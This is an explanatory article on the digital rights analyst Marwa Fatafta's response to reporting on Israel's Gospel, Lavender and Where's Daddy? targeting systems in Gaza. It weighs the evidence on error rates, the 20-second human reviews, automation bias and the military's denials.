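# Marwa Fatafta on Israel's AI targeting systems in Gaza: her response to the Gospel and Lavender reports

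## The reports on the Gospel and Lavender, and Fatafta's replies

Marwa Fatafta is a Palestinian digital rights analyst who criticizes the software the Israeli military has used to pick targets in Gaza. The Gospel (in Hebrew, Habsora) proposes buildings and other structures to attack. Lavender scores people by their suspected links to armed groups, and a tracking system called Where's Daddy? reportedly signals when one of those people has entered the family home. Much of what the public knows about these systems comes from two investigations by the Israeli news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, published in November 2023 and April 2024. Both concern the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, in which militants killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 240. Fatafta argues that such systems automate mass killing and that governments should ban them.

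Fatafta comes from a village near Hebron in the West Bank and lives in Berlin. She is Middle East and North Africa policy and advocacy director at Access Now, a digital rights organisation, and an analyst with Al-Shabaka, a Palestinian policy network. According to her Access Now staff profile, *Marwa Fatafta*, she works on platform accountability, online censorship, surveillance and transnational repression. She previously advised Transparency International's secretariat on the region, according to Al-Shabaka. On the podcast Computer Says Maybe, she told an audience in Mexico City that "the digital occupation of Palestine" had brought her into the field.

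Her earlier work on censorship is directly relevant to the targeting systems. She wrote Access Now's report on how Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, suppressed Palestinian and pro-Palestinian posts. In an interview with the Italian daily il manifesto, Branca's *Marwa Fatafta* (2024), she explained that after 7 October Meta had lowered how certain its software had to be before it hid a comment from Palestine as hate speech, so it hid innocuous comments too. The accounts of Lavender describe a similar cut-off, which somebody can lower to flag more people.

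### The Gospel report

The first of the two investigations, +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, appeared on 30 November 2023. Its author, the journalist Yuval Abraham, spoke to seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, several of them on condition of anonymity, and reported their accounts alongside Palestinian testimony, casualty data and official statements. The phrase in the title came from a former officer, and some of the seven were describing their work in earlier operations, so the report is better evidence of how the military organised its targeting than of how any particular strike in autumn 2023 came about.

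Nobody disputed that the system existed. The military had announced on 2 November that it was using Habsora to "produce targets at a fast pace". Earlier that year Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had told an interviewer about a targets division of hundreds of officers and soldiers that worked with AI. The army had set up the division in 2019.

Abraham's sources described the Gospel as a tool that recommends sites to bomb and takes in more data than tens of thousands of intelligence officers could process. In OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), Tal Mimran, a Hebrew University lecturer who had worked for the Israeli government on targeting, explained that other systems gather and classify the intelligence, the Gospel turns the result into a recommendation, and a human analyst decides whether to pass it on. A contributor to Al Jazeera's television programme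 *Israel turns to a new AI system in war on Gaza* (December 2023) identified the earlier systems as Alchemist, which collects information, and Fire Factory, which analyses it.

Every proposed strike on a private home has a file that estimates how many civilians the strike would kill, and commanders set a limit on that number. Under a directive of "Collateral Damage 5", one source told +972 Magazine, officers could act on every file that showed five deaths or fewer. Senior Hamas officials tend to go into the tunnels as soon as a military operation starts, so, the sources said, a system like the Gospel added the ability to find and hit the homes of fairly junior members. The army had not regularly marked those homes for bombing in earlier operations.

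The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, judged in *Israel's Targeting AI* that even the Israeli military was unlikely to have an AI as sophisticated and autonomous as the reports implied. This does little to weaken Fatafta's argument that crude tools were enough to cause the harm she describes. In Access Now's *Artificial Genocidal Intelligence*, her main text on the subject, she and her colleague Daniel Leufer called the systems mundane and "not particularly sophisticated".

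### Lavender and Where's Daddy?

Abraham's second report, +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), was published on 3 April. His six anonymous sources were Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the current war and had worked first-hand with AI to generate targets. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. supplied much of the detail.

By their account, the Israeli army changed its targeting policy before it turned to Lavender. It had used the term "human target" for a senior operative whom it was permitted to kill at home even with civilians around. For each one, an officer had to cross-check the evidence of rank, find the address and contact details, and establish when the person was home. Intelligence staff could do this for a few dozen people. After 7 October, the army extended the category to every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever his rank, and the list grew to tens of thousands.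 The army used Lavender because its staff could not do this work for so many people.

Lavender draws on surveillance data about most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Its developers trained it on records of known Hamas and Islamic Jihad operatives. It learns which characteristics those people share, then looks for them in the rest of the population. The army has not published the list of characteristics. The closest public equivalent is in a 2021 book on human-machine teams, whose pseudonymous author +972 Magazine identified as the commander of Unit 8200, an elite intelligence unit. His examples include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often, though he never mentions Lavender. A source who had worked with the data scientists said the training data also included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil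 defence workers. He thought this made the system more likely to pick out civilians who communicate in similar ways.

Almost everyone in Gaza then receives a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. Officers choose a cut-off, and people rated above it become potential targets. Evidence for this stage also comes from outside the six officers' accounts. +972 Magazine obtained footage and slides of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University in which "Col. Yoav", the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, described a system that ranks people by their similarity to known militants and said his staff set the threshold. He said the system was first used in the fighting of May 2021, and he stressed that people "of flesh and blood" make the decisions.

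B. recalled that his unit attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets, and that the definition of a Hamas operative was at times so broad that Lavender marked police officers and civil defence staff. The number of people marked as suspected militants shifted with these changes and peaked at 37,000, the best-known figure in the report. It is not a count of the people the army attacked. Four of the six officers spoke of a figure of that size, but the military denies that any such kill list exists.

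The officers said that about two weeks into the war, the army allowed its staff to act on Lavender's lists without looking at the intelligence behind them, after a manual check of several hundred names had put the error rate at about 10 per cent. B. said a person spent about 20 seconds reviewing each proposed target before a strike. The military says an analyst independently examines every target.

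Officers still had to find each marked person. Because the surveillance records tied practically everybody in Gaza to a family house, software could match names to addresses automatically. Officers entered the names into Where's Daddy? and other tracking programs, which followed thousands of people at once and sent an alert when one of them came home. A targeting officer then marked the house for bombing. The sources said the programs at first held several thousand names, including members of Hamas's elite Nukhba force and anyone who had entered Israel on 7 October. Later the programs held the names of everyone Lavender had marked. One officer remembered adding about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

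Officers then only had to confirm that the target was male and that the expected civilian deaths fell within the limit. Three sources said that the army used only unguided bombs against junior targets, to save more expensive munitions. These bombs usually brought the whole house down on its occupants. Officers did not verify in real time that the target was still inside, and on several occasions he was not.

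The report's claims about these limits are among its gravest. International law forbids attacks on civilians (distinction) and civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military gain (proportionality). Proportionality requires a judgement about each attack, but the officers described fixed allowances. One source said the army allowed up to 20 civilian deaths for a junior operative in the first weeks, and another said up to 15. B. remembered 15 in the first week, then five, then a higher number again. The army had previously authorised no civilian deaths when killing low-ranking militants. For a battalion or brigade commander, it approved more than 100 on several occasions, and one source gave a figure of about 300 for the strike of 17 October 2023 on Ayman Nofal, who commanded Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade. For comparison, Abraham cites Peter Gersten, an American general in the campaign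 against Islamic State, who said in 2021 that the allowance for a low-level commander was typically zero. The Israeli military told +972 Magazine that it weighs military advantage against expected harm for each target individually.

The six accounts do not fully agree. An officer whom Abraham calls E. said that the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after only a week or two, mainly to conserve bombs. Other sources said that Lavender's lists were approved for general use about two weeks into the war, and that the tracking of everyone on them came some weeks later. If E. is right, much of that bombing came before the period of heaviest reliance on the software. The officers worked in different places and at different times, so the discrepancy does not discredit them, but it leaves unclear how many strikes began with a Lavender score.

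### Two kinds of target, and a human who approves

On paper, the Gospel marks structures from which the army claims militants operate, while Lavender marks individuals. A false positive, meaning a building or person wrongly marked as a military target, is therefore a building of no military use in the Gospel's case and a person whose role has been misjudged in Lavender's. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), published on the legal blog Opinio Juris, calls Lavender's judgments about who belongs to Hamas "algorithm-informed suppositions". In practice the two systems differ less, because Abraham's 2023 sources said the Gospel recommended private homes based on who lived in them, and Where's Daddy? was used to target people on Lavender's list in their homes.

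The Gospel and Lavender are target-generation systems, which sift surveillance data and propose people or buildings to attack. They are a type of decision-support system, software that informs a human decision to attack but does not itself fire. Neither is a fully autonomous weapon, which would select and attack a target without a further human decision. They speed up the early part of the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

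Fatafta and Leufer accept this classification. They divide Israel's AI tools in Gaza into autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons (among which they count remote-controlled quadcopters with machine guns, a loose use of the term), facial recognition and other biometric surveillance, and automated target generation. They put the Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy? in the last category. So Fatafta and the military agree that a person approves each strike, but disagree about how much that approval matters.

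### Fatafta's replies, 2023 to 2026

Her response began within days of the first report. The Al Jazeera programme on the Gospel, which dates from 9 December 2023, lists her as a contributor, along with Mimran, Omar Shakir of Human Rights Watch and the journalist Sophia Goodfriend. Its automatic captions carry no speaker names, however, so no remark in it is safely hers. That includes one contributor's proposal to "upgrade" the term automated apartheid to automated genocide. The statements that are certainly hers start the following spring:

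- 5 May 2024: the il manifesto interview, in which she told Branca that the systems were biased, inaccurate and unreliable, and that technology used in Gaza "will not stay there".
- 9 May 2024: "Artificial Genocidal Intelligence", with Leufer, which treats the systems as an extension of predictive policing, the use of data to forecast who will commit crimes or where.
- August 2024: an online discussion for Al-Shabaka (2024) with Antony Loewenstein, on Gaza as a testing ground for Israel's arms industry.
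- 31 October 2024: a talk in Berlin for Disruption Network Lab (2024), on the tools in use in Gaza and their spread to other countries.
- June 2025: the Mexico City panel, where she spoke at length about cloud services from Google, Amazon and Microsoft.
- 26 October 2025: "AI for War", a policy brief for Al-Shabaka on the complicity of technology companies in what she calls a genocide.
- June 2026: a joint statement by Access Now, Amnesty International and more than 200 other organisations and individuals against AI in the kill chain, with her comment in Access Now's *AI-accelerated warfare must stop* that AI is "the new gunpowder", and a podcast about it with Matt Mahmoudi.

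Over these two and a half years, Fatafta shifted her focus from the software to the companies behind it, and by 2026 she had extended it beyond Gaza to Lebanon and Iran. Her description of how Lavender works changed little. It follows Abraham's reporting and so depends on the same six officers.

In "AI for War", Fatafta goes further than the reports when she writes that the platforms determine algorithmically how much "collateral damage" is acceptable. Abraham's sources said that software estimated how many people were in a house, while the army decided how many of them it was permissible to kill. The distinction matters for accountability, the subject of her brief, because a court can ask a commander why he set the limit at 20.

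## Did AI make the mass killing possible?

In their Access Now article, Fatafta and Leufer write that to judge what a targeting system does to human rights, we should ask what happens if it malfunctions, and then what happens if it works as intended. On the first question, they discuss flawed training data and the people Lavender wrongly marked. Their case for a ban depends more on the second, because a Lavender that identified every militant correctly would still have directed bombs at family homes. If its mistakes were the whole problem, the army could promise better data and slower checks.

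### When the systems work as intended

The two authors argue that the systems did what the army wanted. They cite pressure on soldiers to produce targets, the use of unguided bombs on the homes of alleged junior militants, automated estimates of civilian deaths, and a remark by the army's spokesman about "maximum damage".

A source from the army's targets division told +972 Magazine in 2023 that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". Kochavi, the former chief of staff, said the army had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the division's system produced 100 in a day in May 2021. In 2023 the officer in charge of the target bank told the Jerusalem Post that the army could for the first time generate targets faster than it attacked them.

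The air force rejects the criticism of unguided bombs. Its chief of staff, General Omer Tischler, said the aircraft calculates a release point that lets the pilot hit the target accurately, The Washington Times (2023) reported. His defence concerns only accuracy. By the intelligence officers' account, the army meant to hit the house, and a guided bomb would have killed the family too. In *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the defence think tank RUSI, its analyst Noah Sylvia distinguishes a precise munition, which is likely to hit its intended target, from a discriminate strike, which hits only that target.

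One source told +972 Magazine in 2023 that "nothing happens by accident" because of the estimates in the target files. Sylvia saw no reason to doubt the estimates, given how closely Israel watches Gaza, but The New York Times later reported that the army used a "crude statistical model", according to Nukta's *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*. Which half of the test applies depends on how accurate the estimates were. If they were accurate, commanders approved deaths they foresaw, but if they were crude, some of those deaths count as malfunction.

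Many outlets, including +972 Magazine, quoted the Israeli military's spokesman, Rear Admiral Daniel Hagari, as saying in October 2023 that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy". In a December clarification, the military denied that he had said it (IDF, 2023). It said he had said that the army, while balancing accuracy against the scope of damage, was "focusing on maximum damage", and that he meant damage to Hamas's military apparatus. Fatafta and Leufer quote the "maximum damage" wording, which the military accepts, but leave out its explanation. That explanation partly supports their argument, because the military said it had moved from choosing exactly which Hamas targets to hit to hitting as many as possible, and an army with that aim needs a large supply of targets. The military did not concede that it was trying to harm civilians.

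### Means or excuse?

In their Access Now article, Fatafta and Leufer write that Lavender and the Gospel are "automating mass slaughter and destruction". Four days earlier, Fatafta had told il manifesto that such systems were "designed to automate murder and mass destruction". But in the article she and Leufer also call the campaign "utterly unsophisticated" and say the army hides it behind "a veneer of algorithmic objectivity", which is hard to reconcile with their claim that AI is automating the slaughter.

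If the software automates killing, fewer people would have died without it, but if it only makes the bombing look rigorous, the bombing would have gone ahead with some other justification. Both can be partly true, since a crude system can produce long lists of targets and also make each entry look well founded. The two claims need different evidence, and the value of a ban depends on how far each is true. To the extent that the software serves as an excuse, banning it would save lives only if the people giving the orders needed an excuse.

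In her 2025 brief for Al-Shabaka, Fatafta treats AI as a means of the mass killing and no longer mentions the veneer. She attributes the intent to people, citing Israeli officials who declared that there were no innocent civilians in Gaza. She argues that AI let them carry out a "genocidal logic" with "machine-driven efficiency", and that the technology companies' products played "a central role" in the scale of what followed.

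She also writes that the army reportedly relied "almost entirely" on target-generation systems in the early days of the war. That fits poorly with the officers' account that general approval to act on Lavender's lists came about two weeks in.

### The pace of the bombing

The first evidence that AI made the mass killing possible is the number of targets attacked. The army said it had attacked 15,000 targets by 10 November 2023, 35 days into the war. +972 Magazine compared this with the totals for the four previous major operations in Gaza. Dividing each total by the length of the war gives the daily averages.

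| War | Days | Targets attacked | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | about 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

Intelligence sources told the magazine that the air force, striking 100 to 200 targets a day, had run out of targets of military value after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021. In 2023 it kept up more than twice that pace for five weeks.

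The figures for 2021 complicate the argument, because having AI software did not by itself raise the pace of strikes. The Israeli military already used AI to generate targets that year and called the fighting its first AI war, yet it struck fewer targets a day than in 2012.

Sebastian Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, makes the fullest case that AI was the means of the mass killing. His essay for +972 Magazine opens with a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000, and Halevi said the army had not approved that many. Netanyahu replied that he did not care about targets and told the army to knock down buildings and use every bomb it had.

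This account comes from the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth and relies on unnamed sources who spoke to the journalist Nahum Barnea. The Libertarian Institute's *Netanyahu Demanded the IDF Bomb Homes Without Intelligence* (2025) gives the figure as 1,500 targets a day. But the army counted only 2,687 targets in the first five days, so 1,500 was much more likely the total up to then.

Ben Daniel argues that the government wanted more destruction than the army's procedures could sustain, and that AI helped the army meet that demand by turning intelligence into targets at unprecedented speed. A month later, the shortage of targets had disappeared. He writes that Israel's leaders had stated their intent openly from the start, and that "what AI supplied was the means".

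He also argues that the software's veneer made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate decisions, each legally defensible. Because the laws of war judge attacks one at a time, they barely address the total. By August 2026 the army had looked into only about 150 cases from tens of thousands of attacks, and no senior officer had stood trial, according to Anadolu Agency's (2026) summary of the essay.

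Alongside this, Ben Daniel, who calls the war a genocide, cites the destruction and casualties in Gaza. UN satellite analysis found that by July 2025 the war had damaged or destroyed roughly 193,000 buildings, about 78 per cent of all structures in Gaza. By February 2026 Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 people killed and 171,000 wounded. Israeli military officials, who had routinely disputed the ministry's figures during the fighting, reportedly accepted a toll of around 70,000 in January 2026.

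But Netanyahu's reply complicates the argument, because a prime minister who does not care about targets seems ready to bomb without any software. According to Halevi, a shortage of approved targets held the air force back. The army could fix that by producing candidates faster or by making more people and buildings eligible, and it did both.

### The case that policy did the killing

Several experts +972 Magazine consulted after the Lavender report emphasized target eligibility. In its April 2024 article *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch granted that the technology was problematic but said the way the army used it mattered too, and "those are human decisions". The technology reporter Brian Merchant said the problem was not the AI itself but that it gives militaries "a rationale to be more violent". Ben Saul, a UN special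 rapporteur, said that overreliance on the systems lent the devastation a veneer of rationality, an image Fatafta and Leufer also used a few weeks later.

The best support for this view came in December 2024, when The New York Times published an investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. At 1 p.m. on 7 October, the army issued an order that let mid-ranking officers strike thousands of militants and military sites that had not been a priority in earlier wars, according to a summary in Al-Quds (2024). Officers could put up to 20 civilians at risk in each strike, GDN Online reported, and could now hit rank-and-file fighters at home among relatives and neighbours, instead of only when they were alone outside. The army also removed its limit on how many civilians its strikes could endanger in a day, according to Country News' *Israel loosened rules at start of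 Gaza war*. According to *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, by the conflict monitor Airwars, the group documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, and the Times used its data to show the effect of the change.

Commanders could have made all these decisions without AI, and they issued the order two days before Netanyahu reportedly asked for 5,000 targets. Israeli officials were open about the change. On 12 October, Yoav Limor (2023) wrote in *From Iran and Hezbollah to Gaza and Lebanon* that the war would involve thousands of targets and unprecedented damage, including to people who had until then "benefited from immunity". Where's Daddy? also fits the policy account. A program that detects when a man comes home could help officers strike him after he leaves, but according to the sources, officers used it to strike men while they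 were with their families.

The army could also have chosen many of its first targets without AI. In the first five days it struck 2,687 targets and classed 1,329 of them as "power targets", a category that includes residential towers, universities, banks and government offices. It hit nine power targets in the whole of the 2021 war. Sources who had worked on such strikes told +972 Magazine in 2023 that the strikes were meant to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. A former intelligence official said every building in Gaza has something of Hamas in it, so anyone who wants to turn a high-rise into a target can do so. The Gospel may still have proposed some of these buildings.

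The policy account explains less well how the army found so many junior militants. The order made thousands of them eligible targets, but pilots still needed to know where they lived, and two days later Halevi was still short of approved targets. The policy may also have depended on the software. Some people familiar with the army's practices told the Washington Post that automation enabled the higher tolerance for civilian deaths because it made it easy to generate large numbers of targets, including low-level militants. The military told the newspaper that "if anything, these tools have minimized collateral damage". Slashdot reproduces both statements.

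Strikes on family homes in earlier wars suggest that policy and software each contributed. In the 2014 war, well before the military says it first used a system like Lavender, 606 of the Palestinians killed, about a quarter of the civilian deaths, came from families whose homes Israel had bombed. So the practice did not begin with AI. But the number of families that lost ten or more members rose from 20 in that war to at least 312 in the new war by 11 November 2023.

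### RUSI's view: a useful tool put to the wrong use

Sylvia agrees that people are to blame but thinks the technology played a larger role. After the first report on the Gospel, Sylvia had argued that this kind of model had a more limited role in targeting. By mid-2024 the reporting on Lavender had, in Sylvia's words, "challenged many assumptions".

The RUSI commentary identifies points in the targeting process where AI could spare civilians. Software can sort far more intelligence than analysts can, without errors from fatigue. It can also attach a probability to each identification, and an army that set a high cut-off and required other intelligence to confirm each match would attack fewer people by mistake. During planning, the software could show a commander how many civilians each choice of bomb and location would endanger, which might lead him to cancel the strike. After a strike, staff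 could use the results to correct the model.

Sylvia found no sign that the army was learning from its strikes in this way, and noted the report that it had stopped assessing the damage after attacks on junior militants. Sylvia concluded that the army had used AI "to expand and expedite its target cycle" and that any failures of accuracy "must be blamed solely on human choices".

Lucy Suchman, writing for the AI Now Institute in early 2024, was less willing to separate the tool from its use. She argued that the war had shifted the case for AI targeting from accuracy to the rate of destruction, and had exposed the promise of precision as a pretext. She cites the Hagari quotation, which the military denies, but the military's clarification describes a similar shift towards numbers. Ben Daniel writes that as Israeli bombs became more accurate, more people who were not the intended targets died,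 because precision became an argument for using force more widely. If he is right, the refined system that Sylvia imagines could still lead to more deaths.

Fatafta and Leufer reject even the refined system. They write that there is "no ethical or humane way" to use Lavender or Where's Daddy? because both rest on dehumanizing people. Part of this disagreement is moral, and casualty figures can't settle whether it is wrong to score a whole population for possible attack. The other part is a prediction about whether an army that can produce targets easily will hold back. Gaza is strong evidence on that question, but only for one army in one war, fought under orders that favoured volume from the first day.

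### What the figures cannot show

No public record links individual strikes to the systems that proposed them. The total of 15,000 combines any targets that came from the Gospel, Lavender, analysts working by hand and the army's prewar stock. Even senior commanders may not have known the proportions. A former senior military official said reports to the leadership did not indicate whether a finding came from human analysts or AI, according to the NZ Herald.

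Outsiders therefore infer AI's role from the speed of the strikes. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) argues that Israel's early strikes came so fast that they must have required machine-generated information. Sylvia, more cautiously, thinks the number of targets suggests that people did not fully create each one, or at least did not analyse it thoroughly. This is reasonable, but the bombing was fastest in the first five days, when the army struck about 537 targets a day, compared with about 410 a day over the next 30. By the officers' account, they did not yet have general approval to use Lavender's lists in those first days. Stockpiled targets, some of them perhaps machine-made, and the decision to bring down high-rises may explain more of the early pace than Lavender does.

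The destruction figures are even weaker evidence of AI's role, because the UN's count of damaged buildings covers 21 months of war in which the army also used artillery and bulldozers.

No one can observe the war Israel would have fought without the software. Netanyahu's reported words suggest that Israel would have bombed very heavily anyway, perhaps with less intelligence behind each strike. The military's claim that its tools reduced civilian harm also depends on a comparison with that hypothetical war, and the public record is not enough to test it.

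The evidence best supports a narrower claim, which Ben Daniel also makes, that Israel could kill suspected junior militants and their families on this scale only through "the massive use of AI". That campaign needed tens of thousands of names and addresses, and intelligence staff working by hand had produced only a few dozen. The army has not disclosed how many of the dead were killed in strikes on suspected junior militants.

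## Error rates and the 20-second human review

In their Access Now article, Fatafta and Leufer note that Lavender's training data included civilian employees of Gaza's Hamas government, and that the software then flagged people whose communications or behaviour resembled those of known militants. They say those flagged included police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives and people who merely had the same name as an operative. They add that the system had a 10 per cent error rate, that soldiers spent about 20 seconds confirming that a target was male, and that nobody has a robust way to test such a system's accuracy.

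Their explanation mixes errors that have different causes. A civil defence worker may score highly because the developers trained the software on people like him. A man who shares a militant's name has the wrong record attached to him, which cleaner training data would not fix. B., the senior officer in the Lavender report, said that if a target had given his phone to "his son, his older brother, or just a random man", the army would bomb that person at home with his family. Common Dreams, an American news site, quotes him as saying that this happened often and accounted for most of Lavender's mistakes. Human Rights Watch (2024), in its review of the army's digital tools, also noted that a phone is a poor stand-in for a person, because people in a war zone change phones and numbers at short notice.

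### What the 10 per cent measures

The officers say the figure comes from a manual check of several hundred marked names, done before Lavender's lists received general approval. The army has not published the sample or the criteria.

If that 10% rate held for all 37,000 people on the list at its peak, Lavender had wrongly marked 3,700. This is not an estimate of deaths, because only the army knows how many people on the list it attacked.

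A sample of several hundred names leaves a considerable margin of error. For a random sample of *n* people with a 10 per cent error rate, the usual 95 per cent margin is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / *n*). If staff checked 300 names, the true rate could plausibly lie between 6.6 and 13.4 per cent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people on a list of 37,000. With 900 names, the range narrows to between 8 and 12 per cent, or about 3,000 to 4,400 people. The formula applies only if staff picked the names at random.

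The officers said the cut-off moved, which creates a larger uncertainty because a lower cut-off includes people with lower scores. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, explains the trade-off for facial recognition, where a lower threshold produces more false positives and a higher one misses more of the people the user is looking for. The same applies to Lavender's ratings, so staff cannot reliably apply an error rate they measured at one cut-off to a list drawn up at another.

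The result also depends on what the checkers counted as a mistake. +972 Magazine put "errors" in quotation marks and described them as what the army regarded as errors. If the checkers used a broad definition of a Hamas operative, they would have counted a police officer as a correct match. The share of people it was illegal to attack could then have been well above 10 per cent.

News outlets have also described the figure in ways that mean different things. Meyer (2024), in *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war*, wrote that the system was "only 90% accurate in identifying militants". According to IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, internal checks found that at least 10 per cent of the targets had no apparent association with Hamas. An invented example shows how much these statements can differ. Suppose an army scores 500,000 people, of whom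 30,000 are militants, and its test correctly classifies 90 per cent of the militants and 90 per cent of everyone else.

| Invented figures | Militants | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People scored | 30,000 | 470,000 | 500,000 |
| Marked as militants | 27,000 | 47,000 | 74,000 |
| Not marked | 3,000 | 423,000 | 426,000 |

Although this test is "90% accurate", almost 64 per cent of the people it marks are not militants. Non-militants outnumber militants so heavily that a small error rate among them produces many mistakes. To reduce the share of non-militants among the marked people to 10 per cent, a test that caught the same 27,000 militants could mark no more than 3,000 non-militants. It would have to classify 99.4 per cent of non-militants correctly.

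The officers' account supports the reading less damaging to the army. Staff started from names Lavender had already marked, so they measured the share who had been marked wrongly, and 3,700 is the right figure. Their check could not show how many militants the software had missed. Fatafta's 2025 brief refers to a "high error rate", but this also lacks a comparison because the army has not published an error rate for analysts working by hand.

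### Can anyone test it?

Fatafta and Leufer argue that verifying someone's affiliation with Hamas is extremely complex and that machine learning cannot reliably predict complex human attributes. They compare Lavender with predictive policing based on arrest records, which are only a proxy for who committed crimes.

The likely training method strengthens their point. Human Rights Watch concluded from the 2023 lecture by Unit 8200's head of data science that the tool he described uses positive-unlabelled learning. It believes the tool is Lavender or a closely related system. In this method, developers give the software a set of people they already believe to be militants and a much larger set whose status they have not confirmed. Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist at Berlin's Weizenbaum Institute, described the same method in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026),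 about a paper he wrote with the international lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock.

Nobody can calculate this method's false-positive rate from the training data alone. An unlabelled man with a high score may be a militant or a mistake, and somebody has to investigate him to find out. An army could test the software by having analysts who did not know the scores investigate a random sample, though this would be slow and imperfect. So the claim that no robust way exists is too strong as a statement about what is possible. The only test the officers described was a single check of several hundred names, which falls well short of such a test.

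Woodcock and Rehak argue that using Lavender leads to systematic violations of international humanitarian law. Woodcock explained that everyone in Gaza has a score, so whoever sets the threshold determines who becomes a target. On that view, false positives are an expected result of using the system. A commander who knows the error rate and still acts on the list has accepted in advance that some of the targets will be wrong.

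### What 20 seconds can catch

At 20 seconds each, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. Spending ten minutes on each name would take almost 6,200 hours.

The 20-second figure comes from one officer, B., who was describing his own routine. Fatafta and Leufer present it as the general practice and call this review the only mandatory check before a bombing. But B. said that once he had confirmed the target was a man, permission to bomb was still "subject to an examination of collateral damage". That examination limited how many other people a strike was expected to kill, but did not establish whether the man was a militant.

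The check could correct a mistaken identity only when Lavender had marked a woman. It would not remove the son, the older brother, the random man with a borrowed phone, a civil defence worker or a namesake. B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

In her 2025 Al-Shabaka brief, Fatafta writes that because gender was the only criterion soldiers applied to Lavender's list in this check, the practice effectively made all Palestinian males, "children and adults alike", legitimate targets. The reporting does not support so broad a claim. Officers checked only people Lavender had already marked, and even at its peak the list held about 3 per cent of Gaza's roughly 1.15 million men and boys. Her claim does hold for the men and boys on the list. Any of them would pass the check, whatever the reason for his score, and the army could enlarge that group by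 lowering the cut-off.

### Automation bias, or orders?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it. Human Rights Watch attributes this bias partly to a belief that software is more neutral than people. It cites studies, some on military uses, in which people examined automated results less closely and kept relying on them despite contradictory information. It also says people rely too heavily on such tools when they work fast, under stress or under pressure to produce many targets, a risk the International Committee of the Red Cross has also identified.

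An unexplained score makes this worse. An analyst given only a rating of 83 must either redo the work or trust the number, whereas one told that a man met a known commander twice can ask who saw them and when. Andersin warns in *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, a post for West Point's Lieber Institute, that a misleadingly high confidence score can anchor a commander's judgement, so that he no longer assesses the recommendation critically. A good record has a similar effect, because if nine recommendations in ten are correct, a reviewer has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

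Neither Human Rights Watch nor Andersin measured automation bias among Israeli officers. The officers' own account suggests a simpler explanation, because they said the army had stopped requiring them to examine the intelligence behind each name. Officers who skipped that review because their superiors had told them it was unnecessary may not have been biased. B. also said he did dozens of the 20-second checks a day. Fifty of them take less than 17 minutes, so the checks alone did not fill his day, although he had other work to do on each target.

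In the 2024 article, Fatafta and Leufer write that the systems offload "human responsibility for life-and-death decisions", which describes an institution's actions as well as an analyst's thinking. The article does not use the term "automation bias". One of +972 Magazine's sources used the phrase "rubber stamp", and the joint statement that Access Now and its partners issued in June 2026 uses "rubber-stamping".

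Andersin's legal conclusion doesn't depend on which explanation is right. She writes that checking only whether a target is male can never satisfy the principle of distinction, even if officers did it only occasionally. But her findings about Israel are conditional on the reports being correct, and in her longer article she says the reports are difficult to verify. There she recommends that commanders learn more about how the software works and take enough time to verify its recommendations, but she does not ask for a ban.

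### The military's reply

The Israeli military rejects most of this account. In a statement to the Guardian in April 2024, it said Lavender was "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" to keep information about armed groups' operatives up to date. It said the database was not a list of confirmed operatives it could attack. Meyer reported that the military also denied having AI that identifies militants or predicts who might be one.

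*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) summarizes the military's account, in which analysts independently examine each target and verify that it meets the criteria in international law and the army's own directives. On a June 2024 page of its website, which Andersin cites, the military says that recommendations draw on intercepted signals, geospatial data, human sources and open sources, and that a commander makes the final decision. The military also says it calls off strikes when the expected civilian harm is excessive and investigates exceptional incidents.

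The military expanded on this reply on 1 October 2026, after the release of "NAZA", a documentary by Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor whose title is the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. Ben Kimon (2026) lists the military's points in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*. The military said AI "has never independently selected targets", because only authorized intelligence officers identify them, other professionals plan the strikes, and operational commanders decide. It repeated that Lavender assists analysts and is not a database of approved targets. It said its binding directives had never automatically authorized strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk. It also said that it assesses the results of its strikes, and that these assessments had led to reviews of hundreds of incidents.

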